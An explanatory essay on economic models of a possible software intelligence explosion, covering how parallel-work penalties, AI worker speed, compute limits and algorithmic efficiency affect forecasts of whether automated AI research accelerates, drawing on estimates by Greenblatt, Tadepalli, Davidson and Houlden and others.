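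The working times represent differences in speed. AI workers 50 times as fast as people can do 50 years of human work in one calendar year. Part of that speed comes from working around the clock, which Greenblatt and Lifland count as a factor of three. The number of chips varies so that every company has the same total compute.

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should then make progress at least about 10 times faster, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects slow staff to hold SlowCorp back severely, but fast staff to help AutomatedCorp only a little, has to explain why extra speed stops helping at human speed in particular. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could equally claim that extra speed stops helping at their own speed.

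In the formula, most of AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp comes from speed. It has 50 times as many workers, and each works 50 times as fast. With λ at 0.3, the extra workers multiply labour by 3.2 and the extra speed multiplies it by 50, for a total of 162. With λ at 0.7, the change from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies labour by 154. If that change makes progress 10 times as fast, the labour weight is about 0.46, ignoring differences in quality. With that weight and λ still at 0.7, AutomatedCorp would progress about 21 times as fast as NormalCorp. With Ho and Whitfill's labour weight of one-third and the original λ of 0.3 for the larger workforce, it would progress about 5 times as fast.

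Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why slowing down might hurt more than speeding up helps. People need time to start a task and to switch between tasks, so a week of work may achieve much less than a fiftieth of what a year does. Progress may depend on a few exceptional people, whom NormalCorp already has and SlowCorp lacks. NormalCorp may also have balanced its spending on staff and compute, in which case losing most of its labour would hurt more than a large increase would help, just as a wheat farmer would lose far more from having a hundredth of the water than he would gain from a hundred times as much. They doubt that this balance matters much, because AI research continued to advance while its compute grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years.

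In the online discussion, one reader pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and asked what anyone would do with them. Today's research methods suit today's ratio of staff to chips. If the field had developed with slow staff and abundant chips, it would have automated far more experiments, and SlowCorp would do better. Its poor performance may partly reflect a sudden change of circumstances. AutomatedCorp has the opposite problem, with only 50 H100-years of compute per researcher compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp.

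Another reader thought that near-frontier experiments were the real constraint. He or she argued that labs hadn't been able to run more of them as compute grew after 2012, so that growth wasn't evidence that research can go well with a very different ratio of staff to experiments. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could plan to train its final model with about a thousandth of the compute it might otherwise use, and run many experiments near that smaller size. He estimated that this would set AutomatedCorp back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might recover quickly. The reader found this plausible, but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, which may not be capable enough to learn to reason.

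A reader also objected that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and expected a 10-fold gain instead of 20-fold. Greenblatt agreed that the parallel penalty might be severe, but even if λ is 0.4, 50 times as many workers are equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed. AutomatedCorp's workers are also 50 times as fast, and that part of its advantage doesn't depend on λ.

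### When no number of workers is enough

Like Ho and Whitfill, Trammell objects that the standard model puts no limit on how much parallel work can speed up progress. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In AI research, more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but some calculations within each experiment still need the results of earlier ones.

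Trammell therefore adds a limit to the standard model. At any moment, a laboratory can use only as much research input as its technology allows it to divide, coordinate and recombine. Beyond that point, extra input adds nothing. He calls the technology that sets the limit "parallelization technology", and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Once AI does the research, the outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises:

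- If it rises at least as fast as research input, the standard model's conclusions still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technology being improved, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Past growth does little to show which of these cases is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually held back progress more than an inability to coordinate them, so laboratories would rarely have reached the limit. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

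Automation could also raise the limit abruptly. New AI workers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump, but not an unlimited capacity for parallel work. He doesn't estimate where the limit lies. If it is far above the workforce sizes that forecasters consider, N^λ may still be a reasonable approximation at those sizes.

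### Waiting for experiments

Faster workers can overcome a limit on parallel work if the sequential steps consist of thinking. An AI worker 50 times as fast as a person finishes a 50-day chain of reasoning in one day. But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run that researchers are waiting for.

The formula N^λ · v does not account for this difference. Suppose a project alternates between five days of thinking and five days of waiting for an experiment. If its researchers think 50 times faster, each cycle takes 5.1 days instead of 10, so the project goes less than twice as fast. The same increase in thinking speed would make the project 20 times as fast only if waiting originally took up about 3% of the time.

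More workers could then appear more valuable than faster ones. At λ = 0.4, the formula gives a 4.8-fold increase in labour from 50 times as many workers, compared with a less than twofold gain from faster thinking in this example. But the extra workers would need chips for their experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips, each worker would get a fiftieth as many.

A laboratory can shorten the wait for each result by running its experiments one after another, each on all the chips. Ten experiments that would take ten days if run side by side would then take one day each. The total compute would be the same, but researchers would see each result before planning the next experiment. They would gain from this only if they could plan quickly enough to keep the chips busy.

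It also works only if a laboratory can spread each experiment over more chips without wasting much of their capacity. In the thought experiment, AutomatedCorp could train a model on 50,000 chips for five of its 50 years. A real company would have to finish that run in about five weeks, which would take 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the advantage of having more time for such runs. One reader found this hard because moving data becomes a bottleneck, so ten times as many chips generally don't make a training run ten times as fast.

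Fast researchers could also spend the wait planning the next experiment more carefully. The benefit depends on how much an experiment improves when its designers have the equivalent of 50 days to think about it instead of one. Another reader of *Slow corporations* tentatively expected sharply diminishing returns to this extra thinking, and thought that researchers learn to choose good experiments mostly by running them.

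## How speed gains change what past labour growth implies

Past hiring shows how software progress responds to more researchers, but not how it responds to faster ones. Leave compute aside for now and put the labour formula N^λ · v into Jones's equation:

growth rate of A = θ · N^λ · v · A^(−β)

If headcount grows steadily and speed stays constant, software grows λ/β times as fast as headcount. Forecasters estimate this ratio, r, from past data. If speed grows steadily and headcount stays constant, software grows 1/β times as fast as speed. This second ratio equals r/λ, so a forecaster who knows only r can't calculate it.

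Software progress can respond much more to speed than to headcount. At Tadepalli's central estimate of r = 1.07, each doubling of headcount produces 1.07 doublings of software. Each doubling of speed produces about 1.5 doublings if λ is 0.7, and about 2.7 if λ is 0.4.

Better algorithms would let an automated laboratory run more AI workers on the same chips, and each worker would probably think faster. To apply past data to that laboratory, a forecaster has to know how much of the gain comes from more workers and how much from faster ones.

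### From cheaper AI to research labour

As *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out, the cost of running AI determines how many "virtual workers" can operate in parallel. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that better software cuts the compute needed for each token by a factor of c, and that each worker's speed rises by c^q. On a fixed stock of chips:

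1. The laboratory can generate c times as many tokens in a day.
2. Each worker now gets through c^q times as many tokens, so the number of workers rises by a factor of c^(1−q).
3. Labour therefore rises by a factor of c^(λ(1−q)) · c^q, which simplifies to c^(λ + q(1−λ)).

For example, if costs fall eightfold and q is one-third, workers become twice as fast and the laboratory can run four times as many of them. If λ is 0.7, labour rises 5.3-fold, whereas eight times as many workers at the old speed would have raised it only 4.3-fold. If λ is 0.4, the increases are 3.5-fold and 2.3-fold.

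Greenblatt used this reasoning in an appendix to his January 2025 estimate. He wrote the increase in labour as the cost reduction to the power 0.7, times the speed increase to the power 0.3, times any increase in the useful work done by each token. To connect running costs to training efficiency, he guessed that developers find a doubling of training efficiency about as hard as a 2.38-fold cut in running costs (2 to the power 1.25). He also guessed that speed rises with the cube root of the cost cut, and he conservatively assumed that each token does no more useful work than before.

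On those guesses, the cost cut multiplies labour by 2.38^0.7, or 1.83, and the extra speed multiplies it by another 2.38^0.1, or 1.09. The product is 2, so labour doubles whenever training efficiency doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.0. Greenblatt called the exact match a coincidence. He raised the exponent to 1.1 in his main estimate because a laboratory could also work directly on speed or on the quality of each token.

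The exponent of 1.25 is uncertain. Greenblatt thought anything from 0.5 to 2 was plausible, which means that doubling training efficiency could multiply labour by as little as 1.3 or as much as 3. In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden use a lower range of 0.5 to 1. They infer from research on the best balance between model size and training data that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four.

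Price data offer a rough check on Greenblatt's guess. Tadepalli's figure for the hardware-adjusted fall in running costs, 1.17 log points a year (3.22-fold), comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which combines benchmark scores with archived price lists. Dividing 1.17 by the 0.99 for training efficiency gives 1.18, close to the guess.

But the 90% interval for the running-cost figure, from 1.54 to 6.75 times a year, gives ratios from 0.44 to 1.93, nearly the whole range he considered plausible. The two rates also come from different periods. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, and Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running compute takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Adjusting prices for better hardware wouldn't remove that effect, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to take the extra training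 compute from other uses.

### Correcting an estimate based on headcount

If better software only adds workers, λ has no effect on whether progress accelerates. A low λ means that past hiring contributed little, so ideas must have been fairly easy to find to produce the progress we saw. It also means that extra AI workers will contribute little. These effects cancel exactly, so Tadepalli can divide efficiency growth by staff growth without choosing a value for λ. This works because Tadepalli treats better efficiency as population growth among automated researchers, which only adds workers.

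Speed gains break the cancellation. Past labour contributed through the exponent λ, but future labour contributes through λ + q(1−λ), which is larger whenever q is above zero and λ is below 1. Dividing the second by the first gives the correction:

corrected r = r · (1 + q(1−λ)/λ)

If q is one-third, the correction factor is 1.14 when λ is 0.7 and 1.5 when λ is 0.4. Tadepalli did not make this correction. The table applies the formula to Tadepalli's 1.07 for a range of values.

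| λ | No speed gain (q = 0) | q = 1/6 | q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.78 | 2.50 |

The correction also means that a lower estimate of r from past data is enough for acceleration. With q at one-third, an uncorrected estimate above 0.88 is enough if λ is 0.7, and one above 0.67 is enough if λ is 0.4. The chess estimate of 0.83 would rise to 0.95 in the first case and to about 1.25 in the second.

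Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations. If the spread of results stays the same on a logarithmic scale, the speed correction raises that share to roughly 68% with λ at 0.7 and 86% with λ at 0.4. Faster AI does not raise capability returns, because they depend on how quickly AI takes over tasks that people still do at human speed. No speed correction could therefore raise the share of simulations with an explosion above 85%, the share in which capability returns exceed 1.

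Davidson was making this point when he told Greenblatt that a lower λ made an explosion slightly more likely. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.4 reduces the effect of a past doubling of headcount from 1.62-fold to 1.32-fold. On Greenblatt's assumptions, it reduces the effect of a future doubling of algorithmic efficiency from 2-fold to 1.68-fold. In log terms, the effect of past labour growth falls by 43%, while the effect of the future efficiency gain falls by only 25%.

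We can't simply multiply every published r by this factor. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is meant to include speed already, since they count faster thinking as extra copies. At their λ of 0.6, doubling every worker's speed is equivalent to having 3.2 times as many workers. But none of their numerical adjustments isolates speed. They mention it only as one possible benefit of improvements made after the main training run, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect of speed their 1.2 includes.

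### The same correction with compute included

Davidson's remark is correct if labour is the only input. If compute is also an input, whether the remark holds depends on whether the parallel penalty applies to compute too.

Greenblatt's own calculation applied the penalty only to labour, so that research input is K^p · (N^λ · v)^(1−p). With λ at 0.7, the fixed-compute ratio was about 0.9, or 0.89 before rounding. Lowering λ to 0.4 changes two things:

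1. Past labour grew by 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28 log points a year instead of 0.49. Research input therefore grew by 0.72 instead of 0.85, and dividing by software growth of 1.25 gives a β of 0.575.
2. In the automated laboratory, labour grows only 0.75 times as fast as software instead of equally fast. With a labour weight of 0.6, the ratio is 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.575, or 0.78.

The lower λ makes acceleration less likely, the opposite of what Davidson expected. Most past growth in research input came from compute, which the lower λ does not affect, so past input growth falls by only 15% while the future gain in labour falls by 25%.

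In the standard model, λ applies to compute as well, so past input growth falls by the full 43% and the ratio rises from 1.11 to 1.45. The correction factor works as it did for labour alone. Without any speed gain, the ratio would be 0.97 at every value of λ. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 1.11, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 1.45.

The next table adds a third case, in which useful compute hasn't grown at all because only near-frontier experiments count. All six values come from putting Greenblatt's inputs into the formulas above. Neither he nor Davidson published the values.

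| Assumption about past compute | Ratio at λ = 0.7 | Ratio at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grew fourfold a year, penalty on labour only | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Compute grew fourfold a year, penalty on labour and compute | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| Useful compute didn't grow | 2.58 | 3.39 |

Davidson argued in the same comment that the number of near-frontier experiments had not increased. If that is right, his remark about λ holds regardless of what the penalty applies to. Greenblatt had assumed fourfold growth. Under that assumption, and with the penalty applied only to labour, a lower λ helps only if q is above 0.57, which is well above his own guess of one-third.

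It isn't obvious which placement of the penalty is better. Two teams can waste chips by running the same experiment, and a laboratory that runs a hundred tests at once can't use the results of one to design the next. Both are reasons to apply the penalty to compute. But a laboratory can also use extra compute for larger tests, which don't duplicate the smaller ones. Faster chips shorten each experiment, whereas additional chips mostly allow more experiments at once, and Greenblatt's fourfold growth includes both. If the penalty applies to the number of chips but not their speed, the answer lies between the first two rows of the table.

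Davidson and Houlden use both placements in the same paper. Their main equation applies λ to labour and compute together, while their formula for the initial speed-up from automation applies it to labour alone. The difference doesn't affect their simulations, which hold compute fixed and take r as given. It would matter to anyone using either equation to estimate r from a period when compute was growing.

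### How much faster cheaper AI thinks

Greenblatt got his q of one-third from the structure of neural networks. A language model sends each token through a series of layers, and a layer can't start until the one before it has finished. Chips can do much of the work within a layer in parallel, so the number of layers limits how quickly the model can write. If a network's proportions stay the same, halving its depth also halves its width and cuts its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) to an eighth. An eightfold cut in the cost of running the model then doubles its speed.

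Greenblatt thought the true gain would be somewhat larger, since smaller layers also run faster and engineers can work on speed directly. He used one-third because he expected these extra gains to be small.

But not every saving makes a network shallower. Davidson and Houlden list several ways to make AI cheaper to run. Some replace a large model with a small one, either by training the small model to imitate the large one (distillation) or by sending easy tasks to a model that is already small. These should make the work faster. But pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model, might leave every layer in place. If half of a cost cut (in log terms) came from shrinking the whole network and the other half had no effect on speed, q would be one-sixth.

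Another of Greenblatt's guesses, which Davidson and Houlden quote, gives the same value of q. He thought a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI workers, each thinking 4 times as fast and considerably more capable. The number of tokens rises 4,000-fold and speed rises 4-fold, so q is ln 4 / ln 4,000, or 0.17. Even this modest speed gain matters when λ is low. With λ at 0.4, and leaving aside the rise in ability, labour grows 63-fold, compared with 28-fold if the whole 4,000-fold increase had come from extra workers at the old speed.

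#### Paying for speed

A laboratory can also make its workers faster by running fewer of them. Chips generate tokens most efficiently when they handle many requests together, because they can then read the model's parameters from memory once for the whole group. Smaller groups lose some of this efficiency but give each worker faster replies.

Doubling speed increases labour only if the cost per token rises by less than a factor of 2^((1−λ)/λ). That limit is about 1.35 when λ is 0.7 and 2.8 when λ is 0.4. If doubling speed also doubles the cost per token, a laboratory should therefore pay for it when λ is 0.4 but not when λ is 0.7.

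A one-time switch to fast service raises the amount of labour but not q, which describes how speed changes as software improves. To raise q, the laboratory would have to put part of each new saving into speed. For example, if an eightfold cut in costs gives it four times as many workers at twice the speed, it could instead pay double for each token and keep its original number of workers at four times the speed. This would raise the total gain in labour from 3.5-fold to 4-fold if λ is 0.4, but lower it from 5.3-fold to 4-fold if λ is 0.7. A forecaster who believes in a severe parallel penalty (a low λ) should therefore expect laboratories to put more of their savings into speed.

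#### Measuring the gain

Tokens per second would be better evidence than the shape of a network, but only when comparing equally capable models. The newest model of 2026 may be no faster than the newest of 2023 simply because it does much harder work. A 2023 model should therefore be compared with the fastest economical 2026 model that performs equally well, with both running on the same chips. The provider's choice between fast and cheap service also has to be the same for both, or the difference in speed will partly reflect that business decision rather than better software.

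If algorithms had cut running costs by a factor of 3.22 a year from the start of 2023 to the start of 2026, the total reduction would be about 33-fold. Over the same period, a model of fixed ability would have become 3.2 times as fast if q is one-third, or 1.8 times as fast if q is one-sixth. The method of *The Price of Progress*, applied to archived speeds instead of prices, could in principle distinguish between these two values of q.

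Even a correct count of tokens per second may overstate the gain. A reasoning model that writes twice as fast finishes no sooner if it has to write twice as much. The value of q depends on how long it takes to complete a research task to a given standard.

Suppose a new model uses an eighth of the compute per token and writes twice as fast, but needs three times as many tokens to match the old model's work. Each task uses 2.7 times less compute but takes 1.5 times as long, so q is −0.41. The correction lowers Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to 0.88 with λ at 0.7 and to 0.41 with λ at 0.4. For q to stay negative, developers would have to keep lengthening the reasoning with each improvement, and later improvements could just as well shorten it. But the example shows that a low λ favours acceleration only if AI that uses less compute also finishes its work sooner.

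The correction also ignores the time that researchers spend waiting for experiments.

### Smarter workers

More capable AI can escape the parallel penalty too. If every researcher becomes twice as productive and their number stays the same, they have no more colleagues to coordinate with than before. Greenblatt's formula therefore multiplies labour by the full increase in the useful work done by each token, with no exponent to reduce it. In his calculation, he had assumed no such increase. After reading Davidson's reply, he said that neglecting it was the biggest difference between their estimates and seemed especially important if the parallel penalty was large.

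Davidson thought that each doubling of the effective compute used to train a model raised the output from a given amount of running compute by one to two doublings. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a model. He concluded that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency was worth about two doublings of parallel labour, the figure that he and Houlden later used.

This figure is easy to misapply, because parallel labour is subject to the penalty. In a reply to the commenter deep, in *All of deep's Comments + Replies*, Greenblatt squared his software growth to allow for the two doublings, which gave his higher fixed-compute ratio of 1.8. But he had already applied the penalty to past labour growth, so if Davidson's two doublings are doublings in the number of workers, the penalty should apply to them too. With λ at 0.7, they are worth 1.4 doublings of labour, and the ratio is 1.24.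 With λ at 0.4, they are worth 0.8, and the ratio is 0.83.

Greenblatt's 1.8 would be right if each AI worker's output doubled twice. A laboratory can get twice the output from the same chips by running twice as many workers or by making each one twice as productive, and only the second avoids the penalty. The evidence could fit either case, but the studies of human productivity behind Davidson's figure are probably closer to the second, since they deal with how much individual people produce.

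The number of extra workers that would match a gain in ability also depends on λ. If an improvement makes each worker 1.5 times as productive, it has the same effect as having 1.8 times as many workers when λ is 0.7, and 2.8 times as many when λ is 0.4. Changing λ while keeping Davidson's two doublings therefore also changes the assumed improvement in each worker.

Greenblatt's estimate of past labour growth needs similar care, because he applied the penalty after his discount for falling quality. If average output per person fell by a third each year, the penalty should apply only to the tripling of headcount. Labour then grew by a factor of 3^0.7 × 2/3, or 1.44, a year instead of 1.62, and the fixed-compute ratio rises from 0.89 to 0.97. With λ at 0.4, labour would have grown by only 3% a year, so almost all past progress would have come from compute and from ideas that were easy to find.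 That is hard to reconcile with how much AI companies pay to hire researchers, and it may be another sign that Greenblatt's discount for quality is too large.

#### Research taste

Another participant in the exchange argued that AI could gain a great deal from better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The participant guessed that the best human researchers have perhaps ten times as much of it as those at the 90th percentile of their profession, despite having nearly the same genes, brain size and experience. If such small differences between people matter so much, AI systems could plausibly go far beyond the best people. This argument extrapolates from a guess about differences among humans to abilities outside the human range.

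Greenblatt agreed that taste could increase the returns. He thought it might raise his model's exponent for converting algorithmic efficiency into labour from 1.0 to 1.3, though he had no strong view on the size of the effect. An exponent of 1.3 raises his fixed-compute ratio from 0.89 to 1.16. He expected good taste to be somewhat tricky to train, but suggested having AI systems predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments and learn from their mistakes, which is more practice than any human researcher could get.

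Tadepalli's model counts better taste only as an efficiency gain on tasks that AI already does, which makes it equivalent to running more copies. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's work doubted that better taste can be converted into a number of workers at all. The reader argued that a few months into an explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances in a month that no number of people working in parallel could match. The equivalent number of workers would then be infinite and could not be estimated from past hiring.

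## When better algorithms make experiments faster and cheaper

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. In a 2020 analysis of image-recognition software, OpenAI found that a network from 2019 could match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. A laboratory that had enough compute for one training run at that standard in 2012 could therefore do 44 in 2019 with the same chips. OpenAI compared the benefit for future research to having more compute.

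A laboratory can also use the saving to finish each experiment sooner. The project in the earlier example alternates between five days of thinking and five days of waiting. Thinking 50 times faster shortens each cycle from 10 days to 5.1. If each experiment also needs only a tenth of the compute, it finishes in half a day and the cycle takes 0.6 days. The number of chips stays the same, so the laboratory avoids the losses of spreading an experiment over more chips.

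### Which experiments get cheaper

OpenAI measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. When that cost falls, a researcher can test an idea on a model as good as GPT-2 for less money. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware explains a factor of six. That would leave a factor of 100 over seven years for software progress, or 0.66 log points a year.

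But laboratories usually prefer training better models to matching old ones with less compute. Suppose a laboratory's frontier run uses 100 units of compute, a near-frontier experiment uses 1 unit, and 900 units are available for experiments. Software then becomes twice as efficient. If the frontier run still uses 100 units, it produces a more capable model, but a near-frontier experiment still uses 1 unit, so the laboratory can still run only 900. If the laboratory instead trains a model of the old standard, the frontier run needs 50 units and each experiment half a unit, so the laboratory can run 1,800 experiments with the same 900 units.

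Whitfill and Wu noticed this in the online discussion of their work on compute bottlenecks, and suggested that a laboratory might "freeze the frontier" to keep the savings. A reader agreed that this could work, at least for a while. Greenblatt proposes a similar trade, in which an automated laboratory plans for a much smaller final model. The drawback of freezing the frontier is that the laboratory's AI gets cheaper without getting more capable, and the laboratory can't test ideas that work only in more capable models.

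Another reader doubted that the compute needed for experiments would fall as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, because most experiments consist of training models, while AI labour consists of running them. OpenAI's analysis contains a little evidence that the rates are similar. The compute needed to run a network that matched AlexNet's performance halved every 15 months, and the compute needed to train one halved every 16. But those networks were tiny by current standards and did nothing like research.

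### Counting the same gain twice

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that because past algorithms made experiments and training runs more efficient, an automated laboratory could keep speeding up both on fixed hardware. That may be true, but a forecaster can't simply add the benefit to an estimate of r from past data, because human researchers' experiments were also becoming more efficient, and this contributed to the software progress in those data.

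A forecaster can handle this consistently in two ways. If K is physical compute, experiments that need less compute partly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the estimated β is lower, and the forecast holds K fixed and lets only labour grow. If research compute is measured as effective compute, A · K, the estimated exponent, β*, is higher, and the forecast lets both labour and effective compute grow with A.

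Under the Cobb-Douglas form, the two methods always agree on whether progress accelerates:

1. They describe the same history only if A^(−β) = A^(λp) · A^(−β*), so β* = β + λp.
2. The effective-compute version accelerates if λ > β*, which means λ > β + λp, or λ(1 − p) > β. This is the condition for the physical-compute version.

With Ho and Whitfill's inputs, the physical version gives a ratio of 0.32, as before. In the effective version, research compute grew by 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 log points a year, so research input grew by 1.88 and r is 0.58. This r needs no reduction for fixed compute, because all of the research input now grows with A. The two ratios produce the same forecast. With λ at 0.6, each doubling of software takes 34% longer than the last in both versions.

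The next table shows what happens when a forecaster mixes the methods.

| Compute in the past data | What grows in the forecast | Ho and Whitfill's inputs | Greenblatt's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Labour | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Effective | Labour and effective compute | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Physical | Labour and effective compute (gain counted twice) | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Effective | Labour (gain left out) | 0.19 | 0.56 |

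Ho and Whitfill's inputs imply almost steady growth if the gain is counted twice, with each doubling taking only 2% longer than the last. Leaving the gain out raises that figure to 77%. With Greenblatt's inputs, counting the gain twice reverses the conclusion.

An extra allowance is justified only if better software will reduce the compute needed for useful experiments more in future than it did in the past. With Greenblatt's inputs, progress accelerates if each doubling of software saves only 0.17 more doublings of experimental compute than before. With Ho and Whitfill's inputs, it would have to save 1.07 more. That is out of reach even if past software improvements saved no experimental compute and each future doubling halves the compute needed, because the increase would then be only 1.

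If instead only near-frontier experiments matter and their number has never grown, Ho and Whitfill's r is 3.9. An automated laboratory that froze its frontier could run more of these experiments as its software improved. Its ratio would therefore need no reduction for fixed compute and would also be 3.9, compared with 1.29 if the number of experiments stayed fixed. This assumes that researchers would learn as much from experiments near a frozen frontier as they did from experiments near a moving one.

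### When labour can't replace experiments

The two methods agree because the Cobb-Douglas form lets a forecaster separate the effect of software on experiments from everything else. They can disagree if labour replaces compute less easily than this form assumes. If the model uses physical compute and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, software can't set off an explosion unless ideas get easier to find.

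A reader pointed out to Whitfill and Wu that this conclusion assumes better algorithms don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI workers and twice as many experiments. Research input then doubles, however poorly workers and experiments substitute for each other, and progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β*. One of the two replied that this had changed their view.

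They then considered software for AI labour and software for experiments separately. If σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly holds back research. Both kinds therefore need returns above the threshold for an explosion, unless human researchers alone could cause one, which is implausible. Rapid progress in running AI more efficiently would not be enough if experiments still needed a lot of compute. The estimates of r from laboratory data use a single measure of software, so they can't show whether both kinds meet the threshold.

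The exchange also led Whitfill and Wu to a lower estimate of σ, 0.89 instead of 2.58, by assuming that better software halves the price of useful compute every eight months. But the equation they posted adjusts only the price. Better software also increased the amount of useful compute each company had, and leaving that out makes σ too low. If wages, prices and compute per employee all grew at steady rates, adjusting both the price and the amount would give a σ of about 1.5, so labour and compute would still be substitutes.

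### Gains that needed growing compute

The comparison of LSTMs and Transformers suggested that some past software progress may have come from larger training runs instead of new research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which the Transformer's advantage is ten times as large in a model of 2025 size as in one of 2018 size. If a company had only enlarged its Transformers over those years, the usual method would still show 0.33 log points of software progress a year.

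*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested algorithmic improvements in small language models by changing one component of a Transformer at a time and measuring how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

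They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Removing the improvements made since 2017 cost the Transformer about the same factor at every size. The LSTM, however, fell further behind as training runs grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a low standard of accuracy and 29 times as much at a higher one. (These figures come from the revised paper and replace the 6.3 and 26 that Epoch AI quotes.)

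Extrapolating to the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023, which was less than the leading models used, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training data accounts for 3.7.
- Improvements that help equally at every scale account for only 2.6.

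The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in log terms. An automated laboratory would lose only the further gains that old inventions deliver as training runs grow, not 88% of its progress. It would keep its existing chips, and a new invention would deliver its full benefit at that scale.

Another of their calculations gives a better idea of that loss. If developers had kept the same modern design and only enlarged their training runs at the historical rate, their software would have appeared to improve by 63% a year (0.49 log points) compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. If Ho and Whitfill's software growth of 1.1 includes this effect in full, research produced only 0.61 of it, and their fixed-compute value falls from 0.32 to 0.18. The same subtraction lowers Greenblatt's value from 0.9 to 0.55. Estimates that hold capability at a fixed,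 low level don't need this subtraction. The nanochat comparison is one of these, and its 0.66 is close to the adjusted 0.61, though it is only one example.

The 100,000-fold extrapolation remains a weak point because it magnifies small errors in the measured trends. Epoch AI quotes a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from the same research, at a somewhat larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might narrow the gap. They didn't test improvements in training data, and their study stops in 2023.

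In Epoch AI's 2026 review, the writer accepts the basic argument. He knows of no model of a software intelligence explosion that treats larger training runs as a separate source of software progress, and concludes that existing estimates of r are therefore too high. An automated laboratory could compensate by finding many improvements that work at any scale, or new designs that work exceptionally well at the scale it already has. He suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already. He puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

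Small experiments may also be a poor way to find the most valuable designs. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and check. Gundlach and colleagues add that such improvements can look modest in small tests, or even make a small model worse. A laboratory could therefore run 44 times as many small experiments and still miss an improvement as important as the Transformer.

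Growing compute may also have helped lower the cost of running AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that most of the fall in cost came from training small models to imitate ever-better large ones. If so, the rate of 1.17 log points a year used in Tadepalli's highest estimate partly reflects the growth of the large models, and would drop once laboratories stopped enlarging them.

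Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test how well methods from small training runs work in large ones. The second test needs enough compute for a frontier run, which few organisations have.

### Shorter training runs

A laboratory has to train new models to benefit from many software improvements, and a training run can take months. If software progress speeds up but training doesn't, training time eventually limits the pace of progress. In one variant of the model they published with Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that the laboratory prevents this by using part of its software progress to halve training time whenever the pace of progress doubles. One doubling of efficiency is enough for each halving, because the laboratory can then train an equally capable model with half the compute,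 and so in half the time on the same chips.

In a typical accelerating case, Davidson and Houlden expect software to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The need to retrain raises this to six, so each doubling of software increases the pace by 12% instead of 15%. After 30 doublings of software, the pace would have doubled five times, and a 90-day training run would take under three days. Without retraining, the pace would reach the same level after 25 doublings.

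When progress is slowing, the effect reverses. The laboratory can train for longer and get more capable models, so progress slows less sharply. If r is exactly 1, retraining has no effect. Retraining therefore affects how fast progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

Davidson and Houlden report how many years of AI progress, at recent rates and from hardware and software combined, the explosion would compress into a shorter period.

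| Outcome | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 56% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 19% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 14% | 12% |

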